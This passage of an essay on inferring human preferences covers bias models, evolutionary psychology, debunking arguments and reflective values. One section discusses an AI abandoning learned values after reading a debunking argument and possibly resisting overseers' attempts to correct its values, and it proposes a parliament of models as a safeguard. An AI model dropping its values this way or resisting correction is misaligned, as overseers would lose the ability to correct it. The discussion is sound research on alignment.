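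*Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners given the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with learners that always assume Boltzmann choices. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who can plan only four steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because she doesn't see a larger one further away. The Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be much better. A savings program could make the same mistake about a young user who has never thought about her pension.

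The learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a robot that watches someone pick up a pack of peanuts at the supermarket. If the robot doesn't know that the almonds were sold out, it will wrongly conclude that she prefers peanuts to almonds. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, by her true reward, of all the options the learner thinks she had, so the learner moves strongly towards the opposite reward function.

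### Learning biases from data

Because a wrong choice model can be so damaging, researchers have tried to learn people's biases together with their rewards. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from many similar tasks, and concluded that it was difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising method that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit systematic errors. This starting point is a normative assumption, because the learner will keep treating behaviour as rational unless the data contradict this.

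The problem is easier if the reward is already known. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who notice only some of the objects on a road. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10 and hitting a parked car loses 100. From 125 trips per driver, the researchers estimated each driver's tendency to overlook cones, ice and parked cars. Their estimates were more accurate for cones than for parked cars. A parked car is so dangerous that even drivers biased to ignore it usually notice it, so the bias is hard to infer from their behaviour. The biases that could do the most harm may therefore be the hardest to estimate.

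People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone whose average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero as she gains experience. If a viewer tries many kinds of film and settles on thrillers, an observer can learn that thrillers are her favourite. But there is no general way to learn how much she likes the others, so the observer can't say what she should watch if no thrillers are available. If her choices instead settle into a Boltzmann pattern, the observer can still learn from them how much she likes each kind.

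In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who misperceives the results of her choices. Suppose half the meals at a restaurant are good, and she remembers all of those correctly but also remembers 40% of the bad meals as good. She will think that 70% of the meals are good. If she misremembers meals at every restaurant this way, she will choose exactly like an unbiased person in a town with better restaurants, so a program that observes only where she eats can never distinguish the two.

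Biechy and colleagues show that experiments can reveal confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. If a program arranges a long enough series of bad results, an unbiased user will switch to something else, while a user with strong confirmation bias will carry on. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on prior beliefs, and it requires the program to deliberately make things worse for the user. They also offer a version that doesn't override the user's choices. Both versions detect a distorted belief but cannot determine whether an accurately informed person wants what she chooses.

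Another approach would be to measure people's errors in tasks where everyone agrees on the reward, such as Oprea's mirrors, and then use the resulting model of choice in tasks where the reward is unknown. Evolutionary theory could help predict which errors carry over. For example, if Dasgupta and Maskin are right about the pull towards early rewards, that pull should affect choices about any reward whose size and approximate date a person can see, whether it is food or money. Researchers could test this. But they can call undervaluing a mirror a mistake because everyone agrees that more money is better than less, and people don't agree in the same way on whether the woman should wait for her 60 dollars.

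## Evolved preferences and reflective values

One way to decide whether the woman should wait for her 60 dollars is to ask what she would want after informed and careful thought. The strongest claim made for evolutionary theory is that it helps answer this question. Whether it does depends partly on what careful thought involves, which philosophers and economists have described in several ways.

### What reflection might involve

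The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences a person shows from her true ones. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. By this standard the woman may truly prefer to wait, because in a calm moment she would feel no urge to take the cash immediately.

The philosopher Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want, rather than what that version would want for herself. The answers can differ. A woman who felt no temptation to spend her savings would have no use for an account that stays locked for a month. But her better-informed self, knowing that the actual woman does feel tempted, would want her to have one.

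Reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made famous in moral philosophy, starts from the judgements a person already makes. She compares her views about particular cases with her general principles and revises whichever she trusts less until they fit together. If she believes that people should save and also that she was right to take the 50 dollars, she can give up either belief or find a reason to treat the case as an exception. Two people with the same facts can end up with different values because they started with different ones.

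In AI research, the best-known proposal is Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. Under this proposal, an AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on the wishes that converge across humanity. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley points out that nobody knows whether this process converges, or whether it could converge on more than one answer.

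The accounts differ on how far a person can change before the resulting preferences are no longer hers. Harsanyi's gives her facts and removes her mistakes, while Yudkowsky's also lets her become more like the person she wishes to be. They also differ on whose reflection counts. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, suggest that this may depend on what a system can affect. A personal assistant that affects only its user may be right to follow her preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's future should not depend on one person's whims.

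### Defining human values by evolution

Dearnaley proposes defining human values biologically, as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer, and considers this a firmer starting point than CEV. These adaptations include a liking for flowers, parks and mild weather, attraction to healthy-looking partners, and a regard for honesty and fairness. Some serve a person and her relatives, such as the wish to have all the money in every bank in town. Others are compromises that let people live in groups, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to other people.

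Dearnaley offers this definition as a description of what people tend to judge right, and sets aside whether those judgements are true. Dearnaley acknowledges that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible hypotheses that are hard to test, so AI systems and people would have to complete the science before they could use the definition to say in detail what human values are.

Even a complete science of evolved preferences would not yield a full reward function. Evolved intuitions rank some outcomes clearly. For example, almost everyone thinks it would be terrible for an AI to kill all humans. They give less guidance on how to balance individual freedom against group cohesion, and little or none on questions our ancestors never faced. They therefore produce only a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. A utility function has to rank every pair, so many utility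 functions fit the same partial ordering. If people agree only that human extinction is the worst of ten outcomes, the other nine can still be ranked in 362,880 different orders.

Dearnaley expects an AI that studied these values to notice that some of them harm people today. For example, a love of sugar and fat can lead to diabetes and heart disease. The AI could respect the craving, act on the values people would have if they had evolved for modern conditions, or develop better weight-loss drugs. Evolutionary psychology does not determine which it should choose. Dearnaley notes that societies mostly leave people alone when little is at stake and use warnings and social pressure when the stakes are higher. Most people want this, because they like sugar but also want to live. For serious cases without an easy fix, Dearnaley falls back on a limited form of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV),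 in which the AI also imagines that people had evolved further, and perhaps stops before the extrapolation converges or diverges.

The woman outside the bakery has an evolved craving for pastry and an evolved wish to stay alive, so both count as human values under the definition. The definition leaves the hardest part, deciding between them, to her reflection.

### Conflict and tribal loyalty

One reader of Dearnaley's proposal objected that human values conflict, so nobody can equate them with what is right. The reader also thought them unsafe to copy into an AI, because ambition and the wish to dominate are as human as fairness. Dearnaley replied that the definition covers only values that the great majority share, though it could include conditional ones. For example, if people who grow up in dangerous times reliably care more about cohesion, that tendency might be an adaptation. Restricting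 the definition to shared values avoids much of the conflict between people, but it also excludes most political disputes.

The same reader pointed out that evolved loyalty favours one's own tribe, and that concern for all of humanity is unusual and developed late. Dearnaley answers that fairness evolved to cover every member of a person's society, and that billions of people who trade with one another now form one society. But many people know about global trade and still favour their own nation, and some are at war with their trading partners. Instincts and facts together do not settle how widely fairness should extend. People who extend it to the whole species are making a further judgement, which others with the same instincts reject.

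Dearnaley takes a different view of the common intuition that intelligent machines deserve moral concern, calling it a mistake because social instincts evolved for dealing with other evolved beings, which people cannot simply design to serve them. Dearnaley presents this as practical advice and adds that concern for machines could put humanity at risk. But Dearnaley still uses fitness to judge an evolved response, although the definition was meant only to describe such responses.

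Dale and Saad describe how an evolutionary explanation could support the opposite conclusion. If people turn out to be biased against digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation available to their ancestors, learning this would give them a reason to distrust the bias.

### The debunking argument

An evolutionary debunking argument uses the origin of a value to undermine a person's justification for holding it. Dale and Saad give an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe this. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has a reason to hold it.

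Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the argument in two premises:

1. Evolution explains why people hold a certain value.
2. Evolution does not track the truth about what is valuable.

The conclusion is that people are not justified in holding the value. It doesn't follow that the value is mistaken, or that the opposite value is right.

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) is the best-known defence of both premises. To support the first, Street points to judgements that people make in very different cultures, such as that they have reason to stay alive, look after their children and return favours. People could have judged the reverse, but anyone who did would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have helped them. On Street's account, selection shaped simpler tendencies to feel that a situation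 calls for a response, and these tendencies influence what people judge when they reflect. The account doesn't require genes to specify a judgement such as "one ought to return favours", so it is compatible with Turner's view that genes cannot locate learned concepts in the brain.

The second premise is aimed at realists, who hold that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes. Street presents them with a dilemma. If selection had no connection with truths about value, human values would match those truths only by luck. If realists reply that ancestors survived because they grasped these truths, they are offering a scientific explanation, and Street thinks there is a better one. A tendency to return favours, like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, links a situation to a useful response, and it would have spread whether or not people really ought to return favours.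 Eyesight is different, because explaining how it helped ancestors requires mentioning that they saw what was there.

Street argues that people cannot rely on reflection to correct selection's influence on their values, because they can only test some of their values against others, and selection has influenced them all. If most of the original values were wrong, a person who made them consistent would have no reason to expect the result to be right.

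Some philosophers reject the second premise. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts fail. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares ethics with mathematics. People believe some theorems because they have understood the proofs. If they likewise hold some moral beliefs because they have recognized good reasons for them, evolution and culture alone don't fully explain those beliefs. But this reply assumes that such reasons exist and that people can recognize them, which is what Street asks realists to explain.

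Kahane objects that the argument proves more than most of its users want. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene use it against particular moral intuitions, such as the feeling that it is worse to push a man in front of a trolley than to divert the trolley towards him. Greene also suggests that people neglect distant strangers because their ancestors could never meet any, which seems to support helping everyone equally. But evolution also explains why people want to help anyone at all, so the same reasoning could support pure selfishness, which evolution explains at least as well.

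In Kahane's analogy, a person who extends an evolved concern to everyone is like a man who counts the blades of grass in his own garden until someone tells him that his garden is nothing special and he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Kahane allows that evolution may have influenced some values more than others, in which case people should lose confidence in each value in proportion to that influence. Even so, Kahane expects a consistent debunker would have to revise far more than Singer and Greene do.

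Kahane's most important point for reward learning is that debunkers assume, though they seldom say so, that the truth about value is independent of what people care about. Otherwise a process could not miss that truth. Street rejects this kind of truth and takes the dilemma as a reason to hold that value depends on people's attitudes. A learner that aims at reflective values doesn't need such a truth either, because its standard is what the person would endorse. How her values evolved is then one more fact for her to consider. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would give up this belief if she knew everything relevant, including how it evolved. The evolutionary facts count against the belief for her, but not for someone who would be unmoved by them.

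### An AI that encounters the argument

Dale and Saad ask what would happen if a capable AI took a debunking argument seriously. A system could learn exactly the right values through inverse reinforcement learning and still abandon them after reading Street. Developers could try to keep such arguments from the system, but the premises are scattered throughout its training data, and it would probably find the rest online. It might also conclude that developers hid the argument because it was good.

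Training a system to respond to some of these arguments carries other risks. It might learn to drop a bias against animals because the bias comes from tribal instincts, and then drop its concern for friends and family for the same reason. It might also apply this reasoning to its own values, which came from imperfectly rational humans who wanted to influence it.

Dale and Saad therefore want AI systems to err on the side of changing their values too little. Responding badly to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while responding well would not make a dangerous system safe. If a savings program ignores a good argument that its user is too impatient, she and its developers can correct it later, but if it accepts a bad argument that comfort in old age has no value, she may lose her pension. Dale and Saad also want overseers to be able to correct the system's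 values, but warn that a system may resist this.

Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems that differ in training and outlook and can act only when most or all of them agree. In their example, developers fine-tune three copies of GPT-4 to take different moral positions, perhaps those of a utilitarian, a believer in moral duties and a defender of common-sense morality. Each copy reads invented evidence that humans evolved to believe early death is bad for reasons unrelated to any moral truth. The copies then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. The test succeeds if at least one copy votes against the killing.

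The safety of this arrangement depends on whether the members make different mistakes. If each had an independent 10% chance of accepting a bad argument, all three would accept it only 0.1% of the time. But copies of one model may share weaknesses. If 5% of bad arguments fool every copy, adding more copies cannot push the failure rate below 5%. A unanimity rule also blocks some good actions. If each member independently approves a good action 90% of the time, a parliament of three members takes it 73% of the time, and a parliament of twenty takes it only 12% of the time.

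Dale and Saad accept that the proposal suits only situations where waiting does little harm, which excludes driving on a motorway, and that its value is largely a question for experiments. The proposal would limit the damage from a bad argument, but it offers no way to tell which evolved values deserve to survive reflection. We have to judge that for each value separately, and the answer differs among three values discussed in earlier sections.

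### Pure time preference

In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey called it ethically indefensible to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones merely because they are later, and he blamed this on weak imagination. According to Kahane, the philosopher Derek Parfit thought it irrational to prefer great agony further in the future to a milder pain sooner.

The question has large consequences for climate policy. Economists often calculate the rate at which to discount future consumption with a formula that goes back to Ramsey:

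discount rate = ρ + η × g

Here ρ is the pure rate of time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4% a year. William Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5%, η at 2 and g at 2%, which gives 5.5%. Stern's rate justifies spending 25 dollars today to prevent 100 dollars of damage a century from now, while Nordhaus's justifies spending 47 cents. The difference in ρ alone accounts for a factor of about four between these amounts.

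Stern argued that a person's date of birth has no moral importance. He discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year only because humanity might not survive, and that rate implies about a 10% chance of extinction within a century. Nordhaus chose discounting parameters that fit the returns people actually demand on investments, and objected to replacing people's preferences with a philosopher's.

Evolutionary theory explains why people are impatient, but its derivation of impatience gives a reflective person little reason to discount the welfare of future people. The catastrophe model's rate of 5.5% matches Nordhaus's figure without lending it much support, because the model's rate is a pure rate, while Nordhaus's mostly reflects the expectation that people will be richer. The part of the evolved rate that reflects population growth doesn't carry over to future people, because a child born in 2126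 will not suffer less in a drought if more children are born that year. The closest equivalent to the mortality part for humanity as a whole is the chance of extinction, which Stern included.

Parfit called the evolutionary explanation of an attitude neutral, except that it undermines the argument that the attitude must be justified because everyone has it. Everyone would have the attitude whether or not it was justified. Kahane thinks that Parfit concedes too little. If only intuition supports the belief that later people matter less, debunking that intuition leaves the belief with no support. A defender of discounting could answer that evolution also explains why people care about their descendants, so the argument threatens both sides.

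Knowing the origin of time preference is therefore a reason to give people's impatience less weight as evidence of how much future generations matter. It is a much weaker reason to overrule the woman's impatience about her own money. She bears the consequences, and she may understand the evolutionary explanation and still prefer to enjoy more of her life while she is young.

### Concern with status

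Evolutionary accounts link the desire for rank to rivalry over mates and jobs. Harsanyi held that a utilitarian who adds up people's preferences should leave out antisocial ones, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that the obligation to satisfy other people's preferences comes from goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require anyone to help her hurt another. Excluding antisocial preferences is a separate step from correcting a person's mistakes, because a sadist who knows all the facts may still want to hurt people.

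Not every concern with status is antisocial. A woman may want her colleagues' respect, or want to be good at her job and treat her rank as evidence that she is. A program could ask her whether she would like her colleagues' pay to fall from $40,000 to $30,000 while hers stayed at $50,000 and nobody thought any better of her. If she would, part of her concern is a wish for others to have less, and Harsanyi would exclude that part.

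The exclusion matters less if everyone cares about rank equally. In the earlier lottery example, the rank term adds 8 to average utility whoever is rich, so leaving it out doesn't change which distribution of wealth comes out best. The exclusion matters when some people care about rank more than others, because a program that counted their concern in full would favor giving the highest places to those who most enjoy looking down on everyone else.

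Harsanyi's reason for excluding envy does not depend on its origin, since love for one's children is equally a product of selection and he had no reason to exclude it. Origin becomes relevant if Samuelson is right that discomfort at other people's success evolved to make up for ignorance about what was attainable. A woman who learns this, and who already knows what she could earn elsewhere, may decide to ignore the discomfort because she no longer needs it as a sign of what is attainable. The program would then have a reason to ask her again, but not to drop the preference without asking.

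### Aversion to shared risk

There are good reasons for aversion to shared risk that have little to do with its evolutionary origin. The preference looks easy to debunk because evolutionary models explain it by the long-run growth of a whole type, which few people care about.

Suppose a million users each have 50,000 dollars in savings and a 1% chance of losing it all. If the risks are independent, about 10,000 people lose their savings, and the others could fully reimburse them by paying about 505 dollars each. If the risk is shared, there is a 99% chance that nobody loses anything and a 1% chance that everyone loses everything, in which case nobody in the group can help. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but people can insure one another only when the risks are independent.

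The case for caution is stronger when a disaster would be irreversible. Dearnaley argues that people should take great care over any irreversible choice, above all one that risks extinction. Someone who cares how many people will live in the distant future even has the same reason for caution as in the evolutionary models.

Reflection can also support a taste for shared risk. When each person's outcome is drawn separately, some people are left with nothing while their neighbours keep everything. The participants in Van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment disliked being either behind or ahead of others, and people who share that dislike have a reason to prefer that everyone win or lose together.

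A person can therefore keep this preference after learning where it came from, but how strongly she holds it should depend on her reasons. If a government guarantees the savings of all one million users, the argument from mutual insurance no longer applies, and she may want the cheap shared fund. A program that had copied the aversion from her evolved reactions would keep paying for separate funds.

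### What people do when they reconsider

Several experiments have tested whether people want to correct their own choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), 110 people, mainly students, first decided which of a set of abstract rules they wanted to follow. Six of the rules were standard principles of rational choice, such as transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A rule that a participant selected could then determine a choice that affected her pay. To check that participants weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each principle. Participants chose the principles about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time.

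Participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to reveal violations. People who had asked for a principle broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict and let them change the lottery choice, drop the principle, do both or do nothing. Participants changed their lottery choices to fit the principle in 47% of cases, dropped the principle in 13% and left the conflict as it was in 37%.

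In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) analysed the same data separately for each principle. If people revise choices because they see them as mistakes, they should revise choices that conflict with a real principle more often than choices that conflict with its opposite. They did so only for transitivity and for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though with smaller effects.

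The results were different for the independence principle, which says that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble should not change a person's preference between them. Expected utility theory depends on this principle, and the Allais problem tests it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment, people revised 31% of conflicting choices to fit independence and 31% to fit its opposite. Bayle and colleagues also report a study by Humphrey and Kruse in which violations persisted after participants read arguments for the principle. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that people may consider such violations rational and intend to keep them. They may also fail to understand the conflict, which Bayle and colleagues think is more likely for the more complicated principles.

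In 2020 Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball reported using a similar procedure on more familiar decisions. They asked 596 Cornell students how they would invest for retirement, showed them where their answers conflicted with the simple principles that make up expected utility theory, and let them reconsider. The revised answers were more consistent with almost all of the principles, with an exception related to regret. The choices were hypothetical, and the students were far from retirement.

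These experiments show that reconsidered choices can differ a good deal from first ones, so a learner meant to infer someone's reflective values should not rely on her first choices alone. But they test consistency, and consistent people can want very different things. For example, someone who always discounts the future at 20% a year violates none of these principles. The experiments also didn't tell participants how their preferences might have evolved. A direct test of the strongest claim would give half the participants the evolutionary explanation of their impatience and the other half an equally long text on another subject, then let both groups revise their choices. If both groups revised their choices equally, the origin of the preference would not matter to these people's reflective values.

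### Whether there is an answer to find

Participants may have left some conflicts unresolved because they needed more time or a clearer explanation. The economist Robert Sugden suggests a more basic problem. With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he criticized behavioural economists for treating a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, with consistent preferences that removing the errors would reveal. Psychology gives no reason to think that such an inner agent exists.

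Suppose a woman chooses cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. She knows what both contain and how they affect her health, and she has made no logical error. Even with more information and better reasoning, she may not learn which she really prefers, because each desire is real when she feels it. After long reflection guided by an adviser, she may settle on fruit, but a different adviser could have led her to cake.

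Evolutionary theory gives some support to this objection. Selection favoured responses that worked in the situations our ancestors faced, whether or not those responses would be consistent in situations that never arose. If Samuelson and Swinkels are right about the hunter's taste for meat, selection did not produce a single underlying value of meat for a program to find.

Some corrections are still possible under this objection. The woman who believes that her employer will not pay the 60 dollars can find out that it will, and she can see that this changes what she should do without having an inner rational agent. Reflection can also still be useful, because people can form a preference by thinking even if they had none to discover. But the objection does mean that a learner may find several sets of reflective values for the same person, with no fact that makes one of them correct.

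In that case the learner can rank only the outcomes that all of these sets rank the same way. This gives a partial ordering for one person, much like the one Dearnaley describes for humanity. Sugden would judge institutions by the opportunities they give people, not by how well they satisfy preferences that an expert has reconstructed. If the woman endorses waiting on a quiet Sunday but taking the 50 dollars when the rent is due, the program could offer her both payments and an optional lock, and let her decide each month.
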